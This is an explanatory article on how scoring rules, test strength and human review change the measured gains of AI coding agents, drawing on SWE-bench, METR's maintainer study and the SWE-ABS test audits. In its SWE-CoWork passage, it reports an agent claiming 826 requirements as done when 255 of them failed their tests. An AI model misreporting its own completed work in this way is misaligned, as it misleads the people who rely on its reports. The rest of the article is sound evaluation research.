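# How scoring rules and automated graders change the measured gains of AI coding agents

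## How a coding agent gets its score

A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works on a codebase in steps, using tools such as a command line. Given a task in ordinary English, such as fixing a bug, it reads and edits files, runs programs and eventually submits a change to the code. The software around the model, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, supplies the prompts and tools, runs the loop that feeds results back to the model, and limits the time or number of steps.

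Researchers compare coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a set procedure for judging each attempt. The usual result is a single percentage, the share of tasks that the agent was judged to have completed. AI companies promote new models with these percentages, and other companies use them to decide which tools to buy, as Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. The judgments usually come from a verifier, which is any automated procedure that decides whether, or how well, an agent's work meets the task. When a newer agent scores higher than an older one, it may be the better programmer, but the rise may also come from how the results were counted.

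### One task, from issue to verdict

Much of the field's practice goes back to *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 tasks built from the history of 12 popular open-source projects written in Python. Such projects are hosted on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users file issues, which are written reports of faults or requests for new features. A developer may respond with a pull request, a proposed set of edits that the project's maintainers merge into the code if they approve.

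One of the tasks comes from Astropy, a library for astronomers. Astropy can read data tables in a format called QDP, but a user reported that it crashed on a file beginning with the line "read serr 1 2". Astropy recognised this command only in capitals. The QDP program itself accepts capitals or lowercase, and the user wanted Astropy to do the same.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it was before the issue was fixed. It submits a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. The grading software then restores the original codebase, installs it, adds tests the agent has never seen, applies the patch and runs the tests. A patch that cannot be applied to the code, even after an automatic attempt to fix its format, scores zero.

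A test here is a short program that runs part of the code and compares the result with the expected one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a very simple case from SymPy, an algebra library. The issue is that the function kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The test calls kernS with that input and checks that it returns the right expression.

The Astropy task has nine tests. One, the fail-to-pass test, fails on the old code and must pass after the patch, which is evidence that the agent repaired the fault. The other eight, the pass-to-pass tests, pass on the old code and must still pass after the patch. They check whether the patch broke something else. The task counts as resolved only if all nine tests pass, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. The resolve rate is the share of tasks that the agent resolves.

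Jimenez and colleagues gave this task to Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic. The model received the relevant source file and wrote its patch in one go, rather than working as an agent, but the patch was graded in the way just described. Claude 2 found the pattern that recognised the command in capitals and rewrote it in small letters, so it no longer matched the capitals used in existing files. The fail-to-pass test still failed, some existing tests now failed too, and the verdict was "unresolved".

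The developer who originally fixed Astropy made the matching ignore capitalization and also made the program accept a lower-case "no" as the mark for a missing value. A known correct change like this, supplied with the task, is called the reference solution, or the gold patch in some sources. An agent's patch does not have to resemble it. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the developer fixed a crash on true-or-false data by passing an extra argument to an existing function, whereas Claude 2 wrote a new conversion function. Claude 2's patch passed all the tests, so the task counted as resolved, though Jimenez and colleagues thought the code could have been more efficient and tidier.

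### Where the tests come from

Software developers wrote these tests for their own projects, not to examine AI systems. Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that both resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They reasoned that a developer who changes the tests has probably added a check for the repair. They then split each pull request, using the edits to test files as the hidden tests and everything else as the reference solution.

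They sorted the tests by running them before and after applying the reference solution. Tests that went from failing to passing are called fail-to-pass, and tests that passed both times are called pass-to-pass. They discarded tasks with no fail-to-pass tests, as well as tasks whose tests call a function that the developer's change had introduced, since no one could guess its name from the issue. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

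The method is cheap, it works for any project with a decent history, and the tasks are work that somebody needed done. Its weakness is that it judges correctness by one developer's solution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that tests in a pull request exist to validate a specific change, not to define a standard that any sound solution could meet. The pass-to-pass tests can also miss damage that an agent does to distant parts of the project, because they come only from the test files that the developer edited.

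### Other graders, and four possible outcomes

Tests suit work whose behaviour a program can check. For other qualities, such as whether a maintainer would want the code, evaluators often use a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or a model uses to score the work. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, scores each solution as a weighted total of rubric items, but a solution that fails a blocking criterion gets 0.

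A language model can also act as the verifier, with or without a rubric, and is then called a model grader. It can assess readability or design, which tests mostly miss, but its judgements may be wrong. Human reviewers are the remaining option. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites GDPVal as an example, in which domain experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole, and describes this approach as resource-intensive.

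These graders differ in strictness, meaning how much a piece of work must satisfy before it counts as a success. They also make mistakes. Where the verdict is a plain pass or fail, four outcomes are possible:

| | Grader passes the work | Grader fails the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is correct** | Correct accept | False reject (false negative) |
| **Work is wrong** | False accept (false positive) | Correct reject |

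The published score is the total of the "passes" column, while the agent's ability is measured by the total of the "correct" row. Suppose an agent does 60 of 100 tasks correctly. If the verifier fails 10 of those and passes 4 of the 40 wrong ones, the score is 54%. An evaluator can't detect either kind of error from the score alone. To find them, the evaluator has to calibrate the verifier by comparing its verdicts with trusted labels, such as careful judgements by several engineers, to learn its error rates or what its scores mean.

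### The benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI released with the SWE-bench team in August 2024. OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them saw a serious flaw. Scores on SWE-bench Verified became the standard figure in announcements of new models, until OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026.

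*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), built for the data company Scale AI, keeps the two groups of tests but has larger tasks. The average reference solution is 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines and 1.7 files in SWE-bench. Of the 1,865 tasks, drawn from 41 codebases, 731 are public, 858 are held back, and 276 come from the private code of startups. People also wrote the requirements for each task and, where it mattered, the function names that the tests expect.

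Datacurve's *DeepSWE* (2026) consists of 113 original tasks, none based on a merged pull request, set in active open-source projects and covering five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE's hand-written verifiers check observable behaviour instead of a particular implementation, and every agent attempts the full set four times in the same harness.

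Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Merrill and Shaw (2025) released in November 2025, covers command-line work more broadly. Its 89 tasks include compiling code, training models and configuring systems. Each task comes with an instruction, a self-contained software environment, a test suite and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). The agent gets one attempt per run and must pass every test, and the final score is an average over three to five runs, according to the evaluation guide *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. Newer versions include the one Marten describes in *Terminal-Bench 4.0*.

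### What a gain can contain

A gain is the difference between two scores, usually an older agent's and a newer one's. It is measured in percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 50% is a gain of 10 points, or a relative increase of 25%. Several things besides ability can change between the two scores, and the difference measures ability alone only if they all stayed the same.

A coding agent's score depends partly on the criterion for counting a task as resolved. In one experiment by Jimenez and colleagues, Claude 2 resolved 110 of the 2,294 tasks, or 4.8%. On another 26, its patch passed every fail-to-pass test but broke something that had worked before. Counting those tasks as resolved would raise the score to 5.9% for the same patches.

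The verifier can change while the criterion stays the same. Terminal-Bench (2026) found a task in version 2.0 whose instructions called for one dialect of the database language SQL while the tests required another. Version 2.1 uses the same dialect in both, so an agent that follows the instructions is more likely to pass.

The score also depends on the task set. With the best harness that OpenAI tried in 2024, its model GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench. Even results reported under the same benchmark name can cover different tasks. Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified results use only 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones Epoch could validate on its own machines.

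The harness, the set-up around the model, may matter more than any of these. OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4 had scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, depending on the harness. More recently, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks in Scale AI's launch results for *SWE-Bench Pro*, and 41.8% in a later version of the paper by Deng and colleagues. The later run used "high" reasoning effort, a setting that governs how long the model works on a problem before it acts. That setting probably explains little of the rise, because on the startups' private code GPT-5 scored 14.9% at medium effort and 15.7% at high. Most of the 18.7-point rise more likely came from the harness.

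The last factor that commonly affects a score is the number of attempts at each task. Pass@1 is the success rate for single attempts, while pass@4 counts a task as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds. An agent with a 50% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt scores 50% on pass@1 and about 94% on pass@4.

Even with all of this held fixed, a benchmark can stop measuring differences once scores reach the highest value it can register. This is called a ceiling effect, and the ceiling may be below 100% if correct work fails on some tasks.

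Measured gains can depend heavily on the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 6 percentage points, or 30 of the 500 tasks. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI reported a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 57 points, or about 417 tasks. Both gains are for leading models working on real codebases, and both benchmarks count a task as solved only if every required test passes. At face value, the first gain suggests that progress had become very slow, and the second that it was extremely fast. OpenAI has since found many flawed tasks in both benchmarks and no longer recommends either.

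## Choosing what counts as success

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro use all-or-nothing scoring, in which a patch must pass every test. A patch that does nine-tenths of the job therefore scores the same as an empty one. The alternative is partial credit, where the agent earns a share of the marks for each requirement it meets. The choice of scoring rule affects how large an improvement looks, even when the agents' work is the same.

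### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

Suppose that every task has ten requirements and that an agent meets each one with probability 0.90. Its average score under partial credit is 90%. To complete a task it must meet all ten, which has a probability of about 35% (0.90^10) if the requirements are independent. A newer agent that meets each requirement with probability 0.95 has an average score only 5 points higher, but it completes about 60% of tasks, a gain of 25 points.

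The result depends heavily on how many requirements a task has:

| Requirements per task | Tasks completed at 0.90 | Tasks completed at 0.95 | Gain in completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 25 points |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 7 points |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 0.6 points |

The gain under partial credit is 5 points in every row. With 50 requirements per task, a company could truthfully say that its new agent completes 15 times as many tasks as the old one, even though the new agent still fails 92% of tasks.

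The gain in completion also depends on the starting point. On tasks with ten requirements, raising the success rate on each requirement from 0.50 to 0.55 lifts completion from 0.1% to 0.25%, a change few benchmarks are large enough to detect. Raising it from 0.95 to 1.00 lifts completion from 60% to 100%. An agent that improves at a steady pace can therefore appear to make no progress for years and then improve suddenly.

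Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument well known in their 2023 paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Other researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which seemed to be missing from smaller language models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and his co-authors argued that the choice of metric had produced many of these jumps. For example, a model that must get every digit of a long sum right scores near zero until its accuracy per digit is high. When they rescored the same answers with a metric that gave credit for near misses, scores rose gradually with model size.

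The figures in the table assume that an agent meets or misses each requirement independently, which is seldom true of real tasks. An agent that misreads an issue will probably fail several requirements at once. If an agent always met or missed all ten requirements together, its completion rate would equal its average score and would rise from 90% to 95%. An agent that misses exactly one requirement on every task also averages 90% but completes no tasks. So an average of 90% on ten-requirement tasks is compatible with any completion rate from 0% to 90%, and an average of 95% with any rate from 50% to 95%. An evaluator who has only the average can't work out the completion rate, or even be sure that it rose.

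A stricter standard for success can shrink or enlarge an agent's measured gain, depending on where the agent improved. A pass/fail score rises only if more attempts newly meet the standard than newly fall short of it. If a new agent turns broken patches into working but messy ones, its test score rises, but a reviewer who insists on tidy code still rejects them. If it instead tidies patches that already worked, the reviewer accepts more of them while the test score stays the same.

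### The same runs under two criteria

The payments company Stripe has published results that show both effects. Prasad, Mak and Kurse (2026), in *Stripe evals*, tested 14 coding agents on 69 scenarios, such as building a checkout page or splitting payments in an online marketplace. Each agent tried every scenario twice with a Stripe plugin that supplies guidance, and twice without it. The results include an average score and a strict pass rate, which requires an agent to satisfy all the necessary criteria. Here are four of the 14, three running on Anthropic models and one on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot:

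| Model | Average score, without → with plugin | Gain | Strict pass rate, without → with plugin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 73.5% → 76.2% | 2.7 | 23.5% → 30.9% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.5% → 86.2% | 2.7 | 35.3% → 36.0% | 0.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.1% → 85.2% | 4.1 | 28.4% → 43.2% | 14.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 69.2% → 75.0% | 5.8 | 21.1% → 25.0% | 3.9 |

The plugin raised Haiku's and Opus's average scores by the same amount, but it raised Haiku's strict pass rate about ten times as much as Opus's. Across all 14 agents, it added a mean of 4.8 points to the average score and 8.1 points to the strict pass rate. The strict pass rate rose more than the average score for nine agents and less for five. The choice of score can also change how agents rank. With the plugin, Opus is a point ahead of Fable on the average score but 7 points behind on the strict pass rate.

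Some of this is chance. Each percentage comes from about 138 runs, so the strict gain for Opus is one extra success. Stripe also has an interest in showing that its plugin works, but that wouldn't explain why two measures of the same runs give different results.

On larger jobs, a big gain under partial credit can disappear under all-or-nothing scoring. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark of 101 assignments, each set in a different open-source project. The agent joins a simulated engineering organisation with a short briefing. It has to collect the requirements from 26 simulated colleagues and from workplace records, some of which conflict, and then write the code. The reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines across 60 files on average (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*), and an assignment counts as solved only if all its tests pass.

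The two best models passed most of the fail-to-pass tests but completed few of the 101 assignments. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests and completed 8 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. The next best model, Seed Evolving, passed 39.1% and completed one.

In a second experiment, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving received the full requirements at the start. Each model's test score rose by about 16 points, to nearly 79% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither completed more assignments than before. A manager who wanted finished assignments would therefore have seen no progress, though a developer who planned to finish the work by hand might have found the new code much more useful.

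Part of the explanation is that an agent can know about a requirement and still fail to meet it. The researchers studied the runs of Opus 5.5 in detail. Cornelißen reports that more than half of the failed tests they could trace to a requirement involved one the agent already knew about. The agent also reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them failed their tests.

These results also show that the requirements of a real task can be far from independent. If an assignment had 20 independent requirements and an agent met each with probability 0.63, it would finish about one assignment in 10,000. The leaders finished 7 or 8 in 101, so their failures were probably concentrated in the harder assignments. With so few completions, the benchmark could easily miss a real improvement of a few points, so "no change" here means only that any change was too small to detect.

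A criterion can also require consistency. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 tasks written by working engineers. Its scoring gives partial credit, except when a change has certain flaws that would make a maintainer reject it. The top model, Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%. But on 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five runs, so no model could have scored above 20% if success required full marks every time.

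Strict criteria don't always produce low scores. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests agents on simulated nine-hour workdays of office work rather than coding. A day counts as solved only if the agent completes every required responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 still solved 69.6% of the 56 days, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. If a day had ten independent responsibilities, a score of 69.6% would mean meeting each one about 96% of the time. All-or-nothing scoring magnifies differences between agents the most in that range.

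The best criterion depends on what happens to the work afterwards. All-or-nothing scoring suits code that will be used without further work. Partial credit suits work that a developer will take over, and it is better at detecting progress on tasks that no agent can complete yet. However, the number of tests passed may be a poor measure of the work's value. For example, a shop's website might pass 95% of its tests and still be unable to take payments. If evaluators publish both scores, readers can see whether a gain came from more finished work or from better unfinished work.

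### Passing the tests and getting merged

All the criteria so far are lists of things to check. A maintainer deciding whether to merge a change judges more broadly whether the project should accept and maintain the code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared that standard with test results.

The earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update*, appeared in August 2025 and used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to complete each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the tests that the human developer had written for it. Its patches passed all of those tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

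METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand and found that none could be merged without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but one of those four still got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting or typing rules. Tests of the program's behaviour can't detect most of these faults, because the program runs the same with or without documentation.

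Partial credit would change this result too. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to make the test-passing patches ready to merge, roughly a third of the time the original work took. By that measure the agent had done most of the job, though none of its patches was ready to merge. METR calls the time estimates very rough, and its staff made them without help from the original developers. With only four test-passing patches, the comparison could show that the two standards differ but couldn't measure the difference precisely.

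METR published a much larger comparison in March 2026. This time, four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, one was from the documentation tool Sphinx and one was from the testing tool pytest. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

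The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing which came from AI. They either accepted a change or requested revisions, and gave their main reason. The results are not directly comparable with those from August, partly because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which had counted as a failure in the earlier study. Nobody had told the agents to write tests. The tasks were also much smaller, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in August.

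For the main analysis, METR showed the maintainers only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and counted the rest as rejected. This would understate the agents' success if the tests often failed good work. Maintainers therefore also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found acceptable work on only one task. METR hadn't chosen those changes at random, but correcting for the error rate estimated from them made little difference to the results.

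The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, again without being told which they were. All 47 had already been merged into the project, but the maintainers accepted 68% of them.

METR uses that figure as its baseline for the noise in human review. Reviewers have different tastes, and the same reviewer may decide differently on another day. Still, the maintainers rated 85% of the human work as at least 80% of the way to a mergeable change. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment, because all the human solutions pass the tests.

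After this adjustment, maintainer acceptance was on average 24.2 points below the test score. The standard error, which is the estimate's typical variation due to chance, was 2.7 points, so luck in which changes were sampled is very unlikely to explain the gap. METR reports that maintainers would not merge about half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

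Some of the rejected changes didn't properly fix the reported problem, which means the tests were too weak to catch the fault. Others broke unrelated code, and many worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The reasons for rejection also show that an improvement can raise the score on one criterion and barely affect another. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many changes went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, so the test score rose while maintainer acceptance hardly changed. Between Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mainly in code quality, which maintainers value but tests mostly don't measure.

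### Whether maintainers saw slower progress

A gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance makes agents look better than they are, but it exaggerates the gain from one model to the next only if it widens. In METR's main analysis, maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point faster to 20 points slower. The difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level, and METR treats it as weak evidence.

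The estimate also changes a great deal with the method of analysis. In this table, a positive figure in the last column means that maintainer acceptance rose more slowly than the test score:

| Analysis | Average gap, in points (standard error) | Difference in yearly gain, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, adjusted for the 68% baseline | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without the adjustment | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
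| Adjusted, state-of-the-art models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Adjusted, scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Adjusted, Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| Adjusted, pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The average gap is large in every row, but the difference in yearly gain goes from strongly positive to negative. Leaving out GPT-5, the only one of the five models that wasn't state of the art at release, cuts the difference by more than half and leaves an estimate that is almost all noise. According to METR, GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than the Anthropic models'. Because it was also one of the newest models, its rejections pulled down the end of the maintainers' trend line.

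Scikit-learn showed the opposite trend, with maintainer acceptance rising faster than the test score, though the standard error is nearly as large as the estimate. Sphinx and pytest show a clear slowdown, but each had only one reviewer, so each trend may partly reflect what one person cares about in code.

The adjustment for the baseline needs a closer look, because it alone reduces the difference from 15.5 points a year to 9.6. Dividing by 0.68 multiplies every maintainer figure by about 1.47, including the yearly gain, and leaves the test scores as they were. From the two versions of METR's results, it is possible to work out roughly what the underlying figures must have been:

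| | Test score | Maintainer acceptance, unadjusted | Maintainer acceptance, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average across the five models | 58% | 23% | 33% |
| Gain per year | 28 points | 12.5 points | 18.4 points |

The adjusted comparison is fairer. If maintainers accept only 68% of code that earlier maintainers had merged, no agent should be expected to reach 100%, and the lower maximum makes every gain look smaller. But dividing by 68% gives the true share of mergeable changes only if maintainers are as likely to accept a good change from an agent as one from a person, and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad changes, the adjusted score is too high.

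The baseline is also uncertain. It rests on 47 human changes, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would have an adjusted score of 62% if the baseline were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

The second table suggests another reason for caution about the slowdown. The yearly gain is about half of the average level under either criterion: 28 points against 58% for the tests, and 12.5 points against 23% for the maintainers. Progress was slower in points when judged by maintainers, but proportional growth was about the same as under the tests, or slightly faster. Dividing by the baseline doesn't change this, because it scales the level and the gain equally.

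METR also converted its results into time horizons. A model's time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes under test grading and about 8 minutes under maintainer review. A gap that looks moderate in percentage points can become a sixfold difference in time horizon. The conversion is shaky because most SWE-bench Verified tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate. METR found the data too noisy to say with confidence whether time horizons grew more slowly under maintainer review.

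### First drafts and finished work

The most important limitation of the March study is that the agents had no chance to revise. In an ordinary project, a developer who gets a request for changes usually fixes the problems and submits the code again. METR treated a request for changes to an agent's code as a final rejection, whereas the human solutions were finished versions that maintainers had already approved. METR therefore doesn't present the gap as a limit on what agents can do, and thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the problems with style and project conventions.

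Other features of the study could push the results in either direction. The maintainers didn't have the automatic checks that normally run on new changes, so they may have missed some faults or been more cautious than usual. They may have recognised some of the human solutions, which had been part of their projects for years, and that would have raised the baseline and lowered the agents' adjusted scores. Overlooking missing tests helped the agents. All the changes came from one harness, and the newest of the five models dates from September 2025, so the gap may be larger or smaller for current agents.

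If a study let agents respond to review comments, success would mean acceptance after revision. The acceptance rate would probably be higher, and the ranking of the models could change, since a model that writes untidy first drafts may be good at following a reviewer's instructions. METR suggests going further and comparing how long AI agents and people take to produce a finished change. That would include the time spent on each round of review, which neither the test score nor the maintainers' first verdict measures.

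## Checking the tests for both kinds of error

Some of the changes that METR's maintainers turned down had passed every test without fixing the reported problem. Such false accepts raise an agent's score, while false rejects of correct work lower it. Audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro have found many errors of both kinds. These errors affect some agents more than others, so they can distort comparisons between agents as well as individual scores.

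### How wrong changes pass

A developer who has fixed a bug usually tests the case described in the issue. Another programmer might make different mistakes, but the developer has no particular reason to test for mistakes nobody has made yet.

Task django-10973 asked for a cleaner way to hand over the password when Django, a Python framework for building websites, opens a command-line session with a PostgreSQL database. The new code was to start the database program with Python's subprocess.run function and put the password in an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program passes to another. Because subprocess.run requires the variable's value to be text, the developer wrapped the password in str(), which turns a number into text. The accompanying test used the password "secret", which is already text. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 agent-written patches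 that left out the conversion and still passed. Those patches failed when they tried a password stored as a number.

It is debatable whether that makes the 25 patches wrong, since the request didn't mention numeric passwords. The error is clearer in another Django task, django-16527. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button that copies a record. Django showed the button to users with permission to change records, but copying creates a new record, so the button should have required permission to add records. One agent's patch required both permissions, so users who could add records but not change them still couldn't see the button. No test included such a user, so the patch passed.

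### Writing tests against plausible mistakes

Yu and colleagues built SWE-ABS to find these gaps automatically. It uses a language model (GPT-5 in the main experiments) to write extra tests for each task in two stages.

The first stage looks for code that the existing tests never run:

1. The model reads the issue, the reference solution and the original tests, and writes a broader set of tests that includes unusual inputs.
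2. It reviews those tests for demands that only the reference solution would meet, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
3. Conventional software traces which lines of code affect the edited lines or depend on them, within the same function or class.
4. A coverage tool records which of those lines the tests run, and the model writes further tests for the lines they missed.

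A test can run a faulty line and still pass if it never compares the affected output with the right answer. In the second stage, the model therefore writes up to two altered versions of the reference solution, called mutants, which are meant to be subtly wrong and still pass the tests. For the Astropy task about QDP files, one mutant recognised commands in any mix of upper and lower case, but accepted only "NO" and "no" as marks for a missing value. The project's tests used only those two spellings, so the mutant passed even though it would have rejected "No".

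Three language models then vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference solution. If a wrong mutant passes the tests, a model writes a new test to catch it. If a mutant that behaves the same as the reference solution fails a test, a model loosens that test. Yu and colleagues labelled 100 mutants by hand and agreed with the models' verdicts on 98.

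The simplest step, adding a first batch of extra tests, caused most of the drop in agents' scores, lowering them by 10.34 points on average. The coverage step increased the drop to 11.30 points, and the mutants increased it to 14.56.

### What happened to scores and gains

Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on patches from 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (about 20%) failed the new ones. The average agent lost 73 of the 500 tasks, a drop of 14.56 points. The losses were spread over 251 tasks, just over half the benchmark. On 150 tasks sampled from SWE-Bench Pro, the average drop was 16.46 points, so its harder tasks did not come with more thorough tests.

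If every agent had lost a fifth of its passes, the gaps between them would have shrunk by a fifth and the ranking would have stayed the same. In fact the losses were uneven enough to reverse the top two:

| Agent | Original tests | Strengthened tests | Passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code (September 2025) | 394 tasks (78.8%) | 311 tasks (62.2%) | 83 (21%) |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview (November 2025) | 387 tasks (77.4%) | 327 tasks (65.4%) | 60 (16%) |

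TRAE led the newer agent by 7 tasks under the original tests, but it lost 23 more passes than the newer agent under the strengthened tests and fell 16 tasks behind. Switching from TRAE to the newer agent would therefore have shown a loss of 1.4 points under the original tests and a gain of 3.2 points under the strengthened ones. All 30 agents changed rank, though some of those changes may be chance, because many agents were only a few tasks apart.

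The full results also include successive versions of the same product or model, which makes it possible to compare the gains directly:

| Older and newer version | Gain, original tests | Gain, strengthened tests |
|---|---|---|
| TRAE, May to September 2025 | 8.2 (70.6% → 78.8%) | 8.0 (54.2% → 62.2%) |
| Warp, June to September 2025 | 4.8 (71.0% → 75.8%) | 9.8 (52.6% → 62.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | 5.8 (64.8% → 70.6%) | 8.6 (45.8% → 54.4%) |
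| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 20.6 (53.6% → 74.2%) | 16.0 (40.8% → 56.8%) |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.0 (65.0% → 66.0%) | −1.0 (48.6% → 47.6%) |

Both versions of TRAE lost about 16 points, so the gain hardly changed. The older version of Warp had many more false accepts than the newer one, and these had hidden half of Warp's improvement. Gemini's gain shrank because the newer model had more passes that could be overturned. GPT-5.1's one-point gain was only five tasks, which is too few to mean much under either set of tests. Weak tests inflated every score here, but they didn't consistently inflate the gains.

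### Whether the stronger tests were fair

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that, for the same set of patches, adding tests that must all pass can only lower a score or leave it unchanged. Even absurd tests would have lowered the score. The 2,184 rejections are therefore evidence of false accepts only if the new tests require nothing beyond what the issue requires.

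Yu and colleagues therefore inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 had tests tied to incidental features of the reference solution. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when it displayed certain data. The developer's fix happened to cut the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required every solution to stay within that limit. Yu and colleagues rewrote or deleted such tests before calculating the results above.

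They also calculated a more cautious version that left those 53 tasks out of the strengthening. It rejected 1,683 patches, or 15% of the original passes, and the average drop was 11.22 points. The 53 tasks make up 11% of the benchmark but accounted for 23% of the rejections, even after the repairs. Their original tests may have been unusually weak, or some unfair demands may have remained.

The other evidence on fairness is weaker. Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of mistake, and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. They had no category for correct patches. They also describe the 53 tasks out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues object that this is the share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests would reject.

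An earlier audit called PatchDiff, which Wu and colleagues review, shows how hard it can be to settle such cases. It covered 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. Running all of the projects' own tests, not just the ones the benchmark uses, exposed 68 faulty patches, or 8%. Automatically generated tests also revealed 260 patches that behaved differently from the reference solution. The PatchDiff researchers examined 77 of those by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Issues are often too vague to determine what the code should do with an unusual input. The 20% from SWE-ABS probably includes some patches that careful reviewers would disagree about.

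The number of false accepts that researchers find also depends on how hard they look. Boxi Yu, who was lead author on SWE-ABS, had led a milder effort the year before. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to find where a project needed extra tests and write them. The researchers then ran each agent's patch and the reference solution on the new tests, and two of them reviewed any task where the results differed. In seaborn, a charting library, one issue required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The project's test covered only data points with both coordinates missing, so it passed one agent's patch that stopped with an error when a single coordinate was missing.

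UTBoost (Yu and colleagues) found inadequate tests on 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of 584 patches that had passed the tests for those tasks, 92 were wrong. The paper also found faults in the benchmark's log parser, the software that reads the test results. When a result ran over two lines, the parser could mistake a comment for the name of the test. Correcting the parser exposed 79 wrong patches, and correcting both the parser and the tests exposed 169. At the top of the leaderboard at the time, Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% and devlo's from 54.2%, both to 53.6%.

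UTBoost's tests lowered the scores of the 30 agents in the later study by an average of 0.70 points, while SWE-ABS's tests lowered them by 14.56. An evaluator who had run only UTBoost's tests could have concluded that the benchmark's own tests were nearly sound.

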